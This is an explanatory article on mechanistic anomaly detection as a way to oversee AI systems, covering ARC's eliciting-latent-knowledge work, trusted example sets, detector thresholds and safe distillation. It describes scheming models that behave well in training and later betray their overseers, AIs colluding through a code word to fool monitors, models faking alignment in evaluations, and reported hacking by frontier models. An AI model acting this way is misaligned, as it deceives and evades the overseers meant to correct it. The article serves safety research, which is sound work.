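# Whether anomaly-based oversight can scale to open-ended deployment

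## Anomaly detection as a weaker form of eliciting latent knowledge

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed way to supervise an AI system by monitoring how it produces its outputs. Developers first collect examples in which they are confident the system behaved well. A detector then compares the internal computation behind each new output with the computation behind those examples, and flags the output if it was produced differently. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, introduced the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ARC offered it as a possible solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem it had posed a year earlier. ELK is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents about the world, even where humans can't check the answer.

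Plain anomaly detection is much older than mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, explained the difference in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan by describing a widget factory. The staff have no list of everything that can go wrong with a widget, but they know the average widget is fine, so they measure each one and hold back any that is several standard deviations from the average. This method breaks down with a capable AI system, because a harmful output may match a good one on every measurement people can make. MAD therefore measures the reasoning that led to the output.

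Anomaly-based oversight means running such a detector on a deployed system and acting on its flags. Nobody has built the full version that ARC had in mind, and people disagree about whether any version could work while a system's tasks, tools and surroundings keep changing. The disagreement is easiest to follow from the example ARC started with.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators, in which an AI protects a diamond. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor, a model trained on human judgements rates the predicted footage, and the vault carries out the sequence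 with the best rating.

People judge plans by the footage, but they care about the diamond. Some action sequences stop the robber. Others let him leave with the diamond but still produce footage of a diamond on its pedestal, so both kinds of plan get the same rating. In the crudest version, from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for lay readers, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour them, but a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat them all, and the designers would have to keep ahead of their own system's ability to fool them.

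Yet the predictor's computation has to distinguish the two cases. Once someone has tampered with the camera, the picture no longer depends on what is happening in the room, so a predictor that still gets the picture right must be using information about the tampering. ELK is the problem of getting that information out of the model.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, a "reporter", which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in scenarios that nobody can follow.

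Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that would do equally well in this training. They supposed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The first reporter, the *direct translator*, converts the values that the predictor has worked out (say, what occupies each point in space) into the human's variables (say, whether the diamond is inside the vault). The second, the *human simulator*, takes only the footage and the action sequence, runs a model of how people draw conclusions, and outputs whatever a person would believe after watching. People were right about every training scenario, so the two reporters give identical answers there and have identical loss. In a theft that no viewer could detect, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator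 would report that it is still there.

Mistakes in the training labels favour a human simulator over a direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces them. Penalising complicated reporters may not fix this. Translation is simple if the predictor has one variable for the diamond's location, but if it tracks individual atoms, translation could be more complicated than simulating human judgement, and the penalty would then select the simulator.

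Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally across all conditions imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between optimally performing models may still produce an imitator. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely that outcome is, so it rules out a guarantee of honesty but leaves open how often training would produce an honest model. It also applies only to methods that have no basis for choosing between models that perform equally well. A method that examines a model's internals could have one, and Friedl and colleagues suggest experimenting with feedback from interpretability tools.

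### The relaxed problem

MAD also uses a model's internals, but it doesn't use a reporter. ARC's proposal starts from a dataset of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. On these inputs, the predictor's outputs follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond that looks consistent across several camera angles and stays in place from frame to frame. The next step is to explain, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, why the model produces this pattern. A simple predictor might produce it by assuming that objects persist, while a more detailed one might model light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. In either case, ARC calls the explanation the "normal reason" for the diamond's appearance on camera. In this narrower task, called relaxed ELK, the overseer only checks whether the normal reason still applies when a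 new input leads the model to predict a diamond on camera.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the footage doesn't change. Normally the footage stays the same because light keeps reflecting from atoms that have stayed in place, but here it stays the same because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. ARC argues that even a replica correct to the last atom would not preserve the normal reason. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas a swap is an enormous disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement. On this view, it may be impossible to steal the diamond and keep it on camera for the normal reason, and ARC is willing to say that a robber who managed it would not have stolen the diamond.

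Under relaxed ELK, the overseer learns only that something is off about one measurement, not who took the diamond or where it went. In exchange, nobody has to translate the model's concepts into human ones, and the explanation can be a mathematical object far too large for anyone to read. The hard requirements that remain are a dataset free of tampering and a usable notion of "explanation". Relaxed ELK also introduces a new problem, because a good outcome that comes about in an unfamiliar way may fail the test too. ARC acknowledges in its post that a clever new defence of the diamond could be flagged.

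### The task in general form

Erik Jenner's group, which works on MAD through experiments, breaks the task into components that apply to any model. As Jenner and colleagues list them, they are:

- a function *f*, in practice usually a neural network, whose anomalies the detector should find;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the behaviour of *f* counts as normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector must sort into normal and anomalous.

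Developers may have untrusted inputs available when they build the detector, but they don't know which ones are anomalous. If these inputs were labeled, the problem would be ordinary supervised classification.

ARC's version is more explicit about what the detector measures. It defines a function *f* that runs the model on an input and maps some property of the output, such as whether the predicted footage shows the diamond, to a real number. On the trusted set *D*, *f(x)* varies around its mean E[*f*]. For a new input *x\**, the detector must determine how much of the difference *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new ones. Comparing explanations in this way requires a further formula, which depends on how "explanation" is defined.

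An unusual reason for a model's output is different from an unusual input or output. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. The input is new, but the model applies the same algorithm, so a good detector should not flag it. A backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, is the opposite case. The prompt and output can both look ordinary even though the computation between them is one that no trusted example used. The distinction also arises in ordinary language models. ARC imagines a story in which one event happens at 12:03pm and the model then writes that a second event happened at 12:04pm. The text would be the same whether the model represents the events as a minute apart or the second as scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first.

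These examples rely on intuition because there is no agreed formal definition of "mechanism" or "reason". Jenner and colleagues call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem, but they propose to make progress without it by building test cases in which people can agree on what is anomalous. ARC instead set out to formalise explanation first. Its plans have changed since 2022, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a pipeline that tracks structure as training adds it to a model and uses that structure to estimate the model's behaviour.

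### Catching a model that turns against its overseers

ARC also proposed using anomaly detection to catch a scheming model, which behaves well in training for strategic reasons but intends to act otherwise when that serves its goals. In ARC's illustration, a video predictor chooses its outputs to maximize the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training in order to survive, then deliberately gives wrong answers in deployment to help a robot rebellion. Much of the same machinery produces the outputs in both phases, but ARC hopes that they vary for different reasons. In training, the outputs vary with the model's beliefs about the video while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas when it turns on its developers, they vary with its strategy. If the detector flagged that change, the developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case, although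 ARC accepts that this won't work where a shutdown would itself cause a catastrophe or where nobody can judge the case.

Xu regards tampering and scheming as two forms of one problem because in both, the model no longer chooses its actions the way it did during training. They differ for the overseer because the outcome of successful tampering looks good however long anyone inspects it, while a sudden betrayal may be obvious to everyone, but only when it is too late.

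Filan asked Xu whether a betrayal would count as an anomaly. Suppose a model checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and tries to take over from then on, but training stops at day 40. On day 50 the model runs the same check it has always run. Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good conduct in training must include the premise that the check always gave the same result, which is no longer true on day 50. The detector should therefore flag any quantity that was constant in training and now has a new value. Xu himself raised the problem that this rule would flag every mention of the year for a model trained on dates up to 2023 and deployed in 2024.

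David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, raises a deeper doubt in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Matolcsi (2025) argues that a schemer behaves well at first and later betrays its overseers for the same reason, to best serve its long-term power. ARC's paperclip example doesn't resolve this doubt, because the model in it was already scheming on the trusted examples. Defenders can reply that the explanation must be more detailed. "It acts to gain power" explains both the good behavior and the betrayal, but "it acts to gain power and calculates that it can't yet win" explains only the good behavior. Jenner and colleagues base their argument on this change in the model's assessment of its chances. The dispute is therefore about how detailed an explanation must be, which a definition of "reason" would have to settle.

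### What scaling to open-ended deployment requires

Deployment is open-ended when tasks, tools and situations keep changing and nobody can list them in advance. Anomaly-based oversight can scale to it only if the detector seldom misses an output that the model produced by tampering or betrayal, and seldom flags a harmless one. Both error rates must stay low as situations grow less like the trusted examples and as models become capable of plans that people can't follow.

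Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a detector that flags everything misses nothing and one that flags nothing raises no false alarms. Matolcsi's point about definitions involves the same tradeoff. Defining "the usual reason" narrowly produces alarms whenever circumstances change, while defining it broadly makes the detector miss the schemer.

The two requirements are compatible in what Xu calls the in-distribution problem. If new inputs come from the same fixed distribution as the trusted ones, and a million trusted examples contain no bad behaviour, then a mechanism that none of them used should turn up in only about one new case in a million. The detector can therefore flag every such mechanism with few false alarms, and more trusted data lowers the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags) further. This argument depends entirely on the distribution staying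 fixed. If an agent gets a new tool, or the world changes around it, unfamiliar mechanisms may become common however large the trusted set is. The problem grows with the number of outputs. At ten million outputs a day (an invented figure), flagging one harmless output in ten thousand means a thousand false alarms daily, and reviewers may be unable to tell what the model was doing.

To detect tampering, ARC says, the method has to work in unfamiliar situations, because the point is to benefit from plans that nobody has tried. For scheming, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and apply extra oversight there, but only while such situations are rare enough to review. ARC also distinguishes a method that would hold for models of any capability from a pragmatic one that works on realistic large networks, and it would welcome either. An argument that rules out the first may not apply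 to the second.

Sceptics raise three objections:

- Networks may have no boundaries between mechanisms clear enough to separate tampering or betrayal from ordinary behaviour.
- Deployment may be novel all the time, so that, as Matolcsi fears, a robber with a slightly different drilling machine is enough to set off the alarm.
- The effort may be better spent on interpretability, which tries to make a model's internals understandable to people, or on AI control, which consists of safety measures that should hold even if the model is trying to get round them.

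The scope of each objection depends on which part of the overseer it targets. The overseer starts with trusted examples, which define what counts as normal. It then compares the reasons behind a new output with the reasons behind those examples, which requires mechanisms it can tell apart. A detector implements this comparison on a real network and scores each output. An alarm threshold determines which scores lead to action, and a procedure for handling harmless novelty has to separate false alarms from real ones.

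## Choosing the examples that define normal behaviour

The trusted set is the overseer's only definition of normal behaviour, so a mistake in it affects every later judgement. ARC requires that the diamond in every trusted example looks safe because it is safe. Developers can't confirm this by checking the outputs, because it depends on why each example turned out well.

Suppose a thief looped the camera feed in a few hundred of the examples, and nobody noticed because the footage looked fine. An explanation of why the diamond appears on camera will then include looped feeds as a cause, so the detector will classify the next looped feed as normal.

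### How clean the set has to be

Even if no trusted example involves tampering, the process that generated the examples may have had some chance of producing it, so a full explanation would give tampering a small probability. ARC therefore asks only that all bad reasons together account for less than some bound, ε, of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. Developers don't have to know which reasons are bad.

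In the simplest version, each of these cases has exactly one reason from a long list. The overseer can remove any set of reasons that together explain at most a fraction ε of the trusted examples, and it flags a new output if removing some such set leaves that output unexplained. Suppose, for illustration, that looped feeds explain one trusted example in 10,000. If developers set ε at one in 100,000, looped feeds are too common to remove, so the detector misses them. If they set ε at one in 1,000, the detector catches looped feeds but also flags every harmless method that is equally rare.

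In ARC's extreme example, ε is one in a billion and the diamond can stay on camera because of any one of a billion equally common types of object permanence (the tendency of things to stay where they are). An input that relies on one particular type then looks as suspicious as tampering. ARC suggests making ε even smaller, or having the AI choose plans whose reasons come up about as often as they did in the trusted set.

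A smaller ε takes more evidence to support. If auditors inspect *n* randomly chosen examples and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that the bad share is below about 3/*n*, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million inspections. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a bad example, but they may not recognise tampering. If every inspector would miss a looped feed, three million clean inspections provide no evidence about how often feeds are looped. Xu told Filan that he simply wanted to assume a clean set, and acknowledged that people might find the assumption unreasonable.

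### Breadth against cleanness

The set also has to be broad, because any harmless way of reaching a good outcome that it lacks could trigger a false alarm. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on the problem, points out that many deployment inputs will differ somewhat from anything in training, and rejects any solution that flags a large amount of behaviour. Avoiding this would require a trusted set that includes long tasks, unusual tools and plans that people wouldn't have thought of, which are the hardest cases for people to certify.

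*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a small company staffed entirely by AIs. The owner wants it to make money without breaking the law or doing things like starting up extra data centres without approval. A human auditor, with AI help, inspects it regularly. Developers train part of the model to predict the auditor's verdict, and the detector checks whether a prediction of "satisfied" was made for the usual reason. The trusted set consists of periods when developers are sure nobody tried to fool the auditor, for instance because they closely watched the company's activities as they happened.

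This works for activities that a close observer can follow. Some may be too complicated to judge even with a detailed audit, and Jenner accepts that the trusted set might then have to come from periods when the company's work was simpler. The detector would have to generalize correctly from simple cases to complex ones, and nobody could check whether an alarm was correct. Jenner suggests treating every such alarm as real and training the AIs to avoid whatever triggered it.

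So how severe the dilemma is depends on whether people can establish the truth with enough effort. If they can, developers can pay for a broader trusted set, and Jenner thinks it might become broad enough to make flagging everything outside it practical, which could be enough to catch a rare betrayal. If no amount of effort can establish the truth, spending more only adds simple examples, and the method needs something else to make the detector generalise properly.

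Matolcsi, whose critique ARC recommends to readers interested in objections to its plans, thinks it is probably impossible to collect examples that are both diverse enough and free of misbehaviour by the AI. A scheming model may already be doing small, invisible subversive things during training, in which case a later open betrayal wouldn't be entirely new.

Matolcsi offers this as a judgement, without measurements, but recent experience gives it some support. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent and that stronger ones will probably take unintended actions to succeed at a task or appear to succeed. A commenter on that post complained that developers supervised frontier models so poorly that they took weeks to notice the models hacking several outside companies. A trusted set built from the logs during those weeks would have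 included the break-ins as examples of normal behaviour.

ARC's bound resolves part of the objection, since a contaminated set is still usable if the contamination stays below ε. It doesn't help with misbehaviour that is both common and hidden. If a model cuts corners undetected in one task out of a hundred, an ε large enough to cover this would also let the overseer reject every harmless method used in fewer than one task in a hundred. Nobody has established how often hidden misbehaviour occurs in closely monitored runs, and experiments are needed to find out how much of it a real detector can tolerate.

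### When the model is already scheming

A scheming model, such as ARC's paperclip maximiser, can give a good output on every trusted example and still fail the requirement, because its reasons are bad. Jenner describes a system in which developers use AIs to monitor other AIs, and all of the AIs secretly want to stage a coup. The developers have staged fake coups to train the monitors to report bad behaviour. But suppose the AIs have a code word that only a real conspirator would use, and a monitor that receives it reports that everything is fine. The detector should flag that this report depends on the code word, whereas earlier reports depended only on whether the monitor had spotted anything bad.

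Jenner admits that the "trusted" examples here come from AIs that are already plotting, and that this feels scary. He writes that, as the sole defence, the method would work only if developers were highly confident in it. Current results don't justify such confidence, because *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found no detector that worked across all the models and tasks it tested. With a schemer, the trusted examples guarantee only that the conditions for betrayal had not yet arisen, so the defence depends on the AI betraying for a reason absent from those examples.

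Stricter auditing of behaviour won't keep a competent schemer out of the set of normal examples, because its record would be as spotless as an honest model's. Filan observed in 2023 that, to collect examples safely, developers would need the model to believe falsely that its actions were real, since a catastrophe during data collection would do real harm. By 2026 Christiano was describing AI systems as fully aware that they are being evaluated. He adds that a model that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation, and that training would reinforce this.

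ARC's newer work starts from this problem. ARC now tries never to assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour, so it doesn't treat a low error rate on 100 random inputs as grounds for believing that the average error rate is low. It is still willing to learn about the outside world from samples, such as how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, because nobody has optimised the world to fool the developers, as training may have done with the model. On this view, developers can use a trusted set to learn what typical inputs look like, but they have to analyse the model's computation to justify trusting it.

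### Safe distillation

ARC has also studied an easier version of the problem, in which people don't have to certify examples one by one. Hilton (2024), in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, calls it safe distillation and describes it as a variant of MAD for cases where developers have a formal specification of what they want to find out. In Matolcsi's account, a second model provides the specification:

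1. Developers have a model *T* that they trust. It is slow, because it works through each question in a very long chain of thought.
2. They train a smarter model *U* to solve the same tasks much faster. For simplicity, both models answer yes-or-no questions, so *U* can learn to agree with *T* almost always.
3. *U* may be a schemer that gives good answers only until it learns that it is in deployment.
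4. In deployment, a detector examines *U*'s computation on each input and flags cases where *T* would have answered differently. It may take no longer than *U* does, so it can't run *T*.

An anomaly can now be defined exactly, as an input on which *U*'s answer differs from *T*'s. Applying this definition doesn't require a theory of reasons, and anyone who doubts a flag can check it by running *T*. An unfamiliar method isn't an anomaly if it leads to the answer *T* would have given. Covering a wide range of situations also becomes easier, because labelling a new one takes computing time instead of human judgement. Developers could even run *T* on a random 1% of deployment inputs, but this would catch only about 1% of betrayals, and a single betrayal might be catastrophic.

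All of this depends on having a suitable *T*. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi calls it "not entirely implausible" that a weaker model, given enough time, could reliably classify each of a stronger model's actions as catastrophic or not. ARC mostly used this assumption as an intermediate step and hoped to drop it later. The assumption doesn't help with plans that *T* would misjudge no matter how much time it had, and those plans are what made tampering a hard problem in the first place.

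Even with a perfect *T*, Matolcsi doesn't see how to build the detector. He grants that it could exist, since *U* solves the same problems as *T* and so should contain the information needed to predict *T*'s answer. ARC's rough idea was to find parts of *U* and *T* that play equivalent roles, and to use those parts of *U* to predict *T*'s answer.

Matolcsi tests this idea on chess. Let *U* be a strong chess-playing network, and let *T* be minimax, the algorithm that finds the best move by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. Minimax would take impossibly long to run, but it defines the best move exactly. *U* and *T* often choose the same move, and the detector has to flag when *U* plays a bad one on purpose. *U* must detect something about the position that lets it avoid the search, and minimax has no component that does this. Matolcsi can't imagine any correspondence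 between the network's activations and parts of the minimax algorithm.

Chess is a deliberately extreme case, but he is no more hopeful about realistic ones. If *U* answers in a single pass through the network while *T* reasons at length in words, it is unclear which of *U*'s internal steps would match which of *T*'s thoughts. The problem gets worse once the models can search the web or consult people, because the reason they usually agree then includes facts about what is on the web and how people reply. No precise mathematical statement about the two models captures those facts.

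In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's post, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to work out from a chess model's internals how much losing its queen hurts its chances against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. For tools, ARC would learn facts about the environment from data, such as that a calculator returns correct results, and then explain the model's behaviour taking those facts as given. The researcher conceded that this second part has had less attention.

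If ARC achieved this, it wouldn't need to match *U* with *T* piece by piece, because it could study *U* directly. But that supports Matolcsi's narrower conclusion that having *T* makes the goal clear without making it much easier to reach. ARC has not yet demonstrated such explanations for a strong chess model, and Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. MAD is now an optional part of ARC's plan and mostly a low priority.

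### Renewing the set during deployment

If no initial set of examples can be broad enough, developers can keep adding to it, as Xu proposed for a fixed distribution. In open-ended deployment, the additions have to come from situations that nobody certified in advance.

Someone must therefore investigate each flagged output before it joins the set, to confirm that it looked good and find out why. If each investigation takes an hour, the thousand false alarms a day imagined earlier would require 125 people working eight-hour days. Outputs that raised no alarm also need inspection. If developers add them unchecked, the detector's own results determine what it is trained on, and any tampering it missed becomes part of the definition of normal.

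How quickly mistakes do damage depends on the rule for accepting a mechanism. If the detector accepts anything it has seen before, as in Xu's fixed-distribution case, one wrongly approved example lets the same trick through from then on. Under ARC's bound, with ten million trusted examples and ε at one in 100,000, the detector keeps flagging a mechanism until it accounts for more than 100 of them. But the same threshold applies to harmless mechanisms, so reviewers would have to approve more than 100 uses of a new tool before the alarms stopped. Repeated reviews also give little protection against a good trick, because whatever fooled the first reviewer will probably fool the next hundred. Once the trick passes the threshold, the detector stops flagging it and reviewers lose their main chance to notice the mistake. Developers could keep the original set as a check on the enlarged one, but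 a detector built on the original set would flag all the harmless changes again.

If developers retrain the model, they can reuse the same inputs, but they have to explain its behaviour again and decide whether its reasons are still acceptable. They certified the reasons behind one set of weights, and the retrained model may produce the same outputs through different computation. Christiano warns that retraining on a flagged betrayal may also backfire, because it gives a model that has learned to avoid penalties an incentive to stop people from detecting the problem.

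## Testing whether a new output has the usual explanation

Once developers have a trusted set of outputs, the overseer has to decide whether a new output came about in the same way. Nobody fully understands a large model's network, but Jenner argues that understanding a small part of it may be enough to decide this.

### Why a partial circuit can be enough

Jenner simplifies the SmartVault's predictor to a two-step network. It first predicts whether the diamond will be safe, stolen behind a screen that shows a picture of it, or stolen with nothing to hide the theft. It then computes the camera image, which is the same for a safe diamond as for a well-made screen. Researchers who study this network only on trusted inputs will find the circuit that leads from "diamond safe" to a picture of a diamond. They will also see other components that never affect the output on trusted inputs, so they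 won't learn what those components do.

This partial circuit still lets the researchers detect tampering. On a trusted input, they can explain the value at each point in the circuit using the values that feed into it. When a thief puts up a screen, the "diamond safe" component is off, so the circuit alone would produce an empty pedestal, yet the network predicts a diamond. Some component outside the circuit must be responsible. The researchers can't tell that this component represents a screen, but they know that it has started to affect the prediction.

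Researchers could spot the mismatch just as easily without the label "diamond safe", using only the list of components and connections. Jenner concludes that a detector needs the circuit but not a human-readable account of it, so a computer could search for the circuit automatically. The search could use causal scrubbing, a technique from the AI safety group Redwood Research that replaces the activations that should be irrelevant under a proposed circuit with activations from other inputs. If the network still performs well on trusted inputs after this replacement, the circuit explains its behaviour there. If performance collapses on a new input under the same replacement, the detector flags that input.

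The search can't reward accuracy alone. A "circuit" that contains the entire network reproduces every output, including those that depend on tampering, so it would never raise an alarm. A useful circuit has to leave out the tampering components, but developers don't know which ones those are.

The circuit also has to start early enough in the computation. A classifier that detects a diamond in predicted footage works the same way whether the diamond is real or the footage shows a perfect picture of one. Xu told Filan that he would therefore test the classifier together with the predictor that supplies the footage. He also considered leaving out the component that invents the plan, so that the detector wouldn't flag a plan just because the AI came up with it in a new way.

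### How much of an output the usual reasons account for

ARC frames the task as dividing the deviation *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] between the usual reasons and new ones. Suppose *f* scores how clearly the footage shows a diamond. Its mean on the trusted set *D* is 50, and a new plan scores 60. If the usual reasons for variation, such as better lighting, account for 7 of the 10 extra points, the overseer wants to know what produced the other 3. The score alone doesn't show how the points divide, because some trusted examples may also have scored 60.

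"The model predicts a diamond because we trained it to predict accurately" is true, but it doesn't distinguish the normal case from a theft behind a screen, where an accurate predictor also predicts a diamond on camera. ARC argues that an explanation based on the weights should exist, because the weights determine what the model does regardless of how training produced them. ARC doesn't require this explanation to be a proof, and doesn't expect anyone to prove that a detailed physical simulation keeps diamonds where they are.

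The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead wants a heuristic argument, which is an estimate that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a circuit of logic gates that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Suppose the average output is 0.49, but would be 0.5 if the signals entering each gate were independent. Running about 10,000 random inputs could reveal the gap, but not its cause. If the cause is that several gates reuse the same input bits, someone can correct the estimate by pointing out the reuse, without running any inputs, and this correction explains the gap.

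The same post illustrates ARC's refusal to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the best available argument implies that a network's average output is 0, but someone tries 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, while a heuristic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the network's structure connects the tested inputs to the rest.

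For the diamond, the estimate starts by treating the pixels as unrelated. Xu points out that a million random pixels would almost never form a picture of a diamond, so if the pixels often do form one, that needs explaining. The explanation is the set of connections in the model that raise the estimated frequency from almost zero to the frequency on the trusted set. If each connection contributes an identifiable part of that increase, a detector can remove some of them and calculate how much of the behaviour the rest still explain.

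### Taking the least favourable explanation

ARC's 2022 proposal extends its rule about removing rare reasons to explanations of this kind:

1. Find an explanation π for why the diamond usually appears safe on the trusted set.
2. Choose a bound ε that is larger than the share of this behaviour that bad reasons could account for.
3. Consider every sub-explanation π′, which keeps some of the mechanisms in π and drops the rest. Call it "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set.
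4. For a new input *x\**, calculate how much of the output each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for, and use the smallest result as the score. A low score means that the output may depend on a bad reason.

Taking the minimum protects against missed tampering. If bad reasons account for at most ε of the trusted behaviour, then one of the candidates is the sub-explanation containing all the good reasons and nothing else. The minimum can't be higher than the result for that candidate, so the score never overstates how much of the output is due to good reasons, even if nobody knows which candidate that is. The argument doesn't depend on where *x\** came from, so it still applies when deployment looks nothing like the trusted set. It does require tampering to have its own mechanism in the explanation, which the detector can drop without dropping good ones.

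In the simplest case, the *N* reasons are disjoint, so each output has exactly one. The reasons occur with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, which add up to *P*. A set of reasons is plausibly good when its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)*P*. The share of reason *j* is *p*ⱼ/*P*.

### A worked example

Suppose the diamond can appear safe for four reasons, with the made-up shares below. The last three columns show how the detector treats a new output that occurs for each reason.

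| Reason | Share of trusted behaviour | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 0.60 | pass | pass | pass |
| A locked door stops the robber | 0.39 | pass | pass | pass |
| A guard dog scares the robber away | 0.009 | pass | pass | flag |
| The robber loops the camera feed | 0.001 | pass | flag | flag |

With ε at 0.002, a plausibly good set must cover at least 0.998 of the trusted behaviour. The set without the looped feed covers 0.999, so it qualifies. Its three remaining reasons explain none of a new output that depends on a looped feed, so that output scores 0 and the detector flags it. The set without the guard dog covers only 0.991, so it does not qualify. Every plausibly good set therefore includes the guard dog, and a new output that depends on the dog scores 1.

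With ε at 0.01, a set has to cover only 0.99, so the detector can drop the dog. It then flags the dog along with the looped feed, although the dog is still harmless. If new outputs arrive in the same proportions as the trusted ones, nine out of ten alarms will be false. With ε at 0.0005, the detector can't drop even the looped feed, so it misses the theft.

By the same reasoning, when reasons are disjoint, the detector flags an output exactly when the reason behind it has a share of at most ε on the trusted set. If the share is at most ε, the set of all the other reasons is plausibly good and explains none of the output, so the score is 0 and the output is flagged. If the share is greater than ε, any set without that reason covers less than 1 − ε of the trusted set, so every plausibly good set includes it and the score is 1.

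Under this rule, the test separates common reasons from rare ones, and it catches tampering only because tampering was rare. If the guard dog had a share of 0.001 and the looped feed 0.009, any ε that flagged the feed would also flag the dog. ε can separate bad reasons from harmless ones without error only if every bad reason is rarer than every harmless one.

A reason that never occurred on the trusted set has a share of zero, so the detector flags it whatever the value of ε. Suppose that after deployment the owners fit a steel shutter, which soon accounts for a fifth of the cases in which the diamond is safe. The detector will flag all of those cases, because the rule depends only on how common a reason was on the trusted set. More trusted data will help only if it includes shutters. Every harmless method that is new in deployment has this problem, and ARC proposes to handle it with a further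 test comparing two sensors.

A detector can also raise false alarms when nothing has changed, as in ARC's example of a billion types of object permanence. ARC calls these alarms mild and manageable, but if 500 harmless methods each accounted for a 0.001 share of outputs, a detector with ε at 0.002 would flag half of all new outputs.

Real reasons overlap, as ARC acknowledges, so most scores would fall between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, suppose the reasons behind 7 of the 10 extra points are too common to drop, while those behind the other 3 together account for less than ε of the trusted variation. The score is then 0.7, and developers have to decide whether that is low enough for an alarm. Overlap also makes the score harder to calculate. If contributions add up, the detector has to remove as much of the new output as it can without removing more than ε of the trusted variation. This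 is a version of the knapsack problem in computer science, which has good approximate solutions. If mechanisms interact, removing one changes how much the others explain, and those solutions may no longer work.

### Why sub-explanations have to resemble terms of a sum

The worked example treats "nobody tries to steal the diamond" as one reason with a share of 0.60. Someone could instead split it by date into 365 reasons, such as "nobody tries to steal the diamond on 3 March", each with a share of about 0.0016. With ε at 0.002, the detector could drop any one of them, so it would flag every day on which nobody tries to steal the diamond. An even more specific rule could accept every input except *x\**. It would explain all of the trusted behaviour and none of the new output, so every new output would score 0.

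ARC therefore says that choosing a sub-explanation should be like picking out terms from a sum. It should not be like training a classifier that can sort individual cases into good and bad however it likes. (ARC's post describes the danger as always being able to find a plausibly good reason that does explain a given case. Because the score is a minimum, the harm comes from always being able to find one that doesn't.)

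Terms that are too broad cause the opposite error. If the explanation had only one term, "the camera feed shows a diamond", that term would cover all of the trusted behaviour and every looped feed. The detector could never drop it, so tampering would always pass. The test needs terms broad enough to group 3 March with 4 March, but narrow enough to separate a looped feed from a locked door.

Heuristic arguments might supply such terms because they build an estimate from connections in the network, which are fixed before *x\** arrives. The date would get its own term only if the model's computation depended on it. In 2022, ARC was trying to detect backdoors in the special case where the variances and covariances of a network's activations are enough to predict how much its output varies on the trusted set. A large trained network may not split into suitable terms, in which case the test fails.

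### Progress on finding explanations

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that there was a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible. It has since adopted a goal that is easier to check, called the matching sampling principle. As ARC stated it in 2025, every type of network should have an algorithm that estimates the network's average output from its weights and an explanation not much longer than the list of weights. For any number of random samples, the algorithm should be at least as accurate as running those samples through the network, and take no more computing time.

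The algorithm could succeed trivially if the explanation contained the answer, so ARC requires the algorithm to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network. In a more practical version, developers must also be able to find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify doubling the cost of training.

ARC's first results were for mathematical problems, such as estimating the size of a region bounded by random planes. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then matched and beat sampling on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest deep networks. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with a statistical summary of the inputs instead of running any inputs through the network. The summary contains means, covariances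 and higher-order quantities that measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method calculates how each layer changes the summary, then takes the average output from the final summary.

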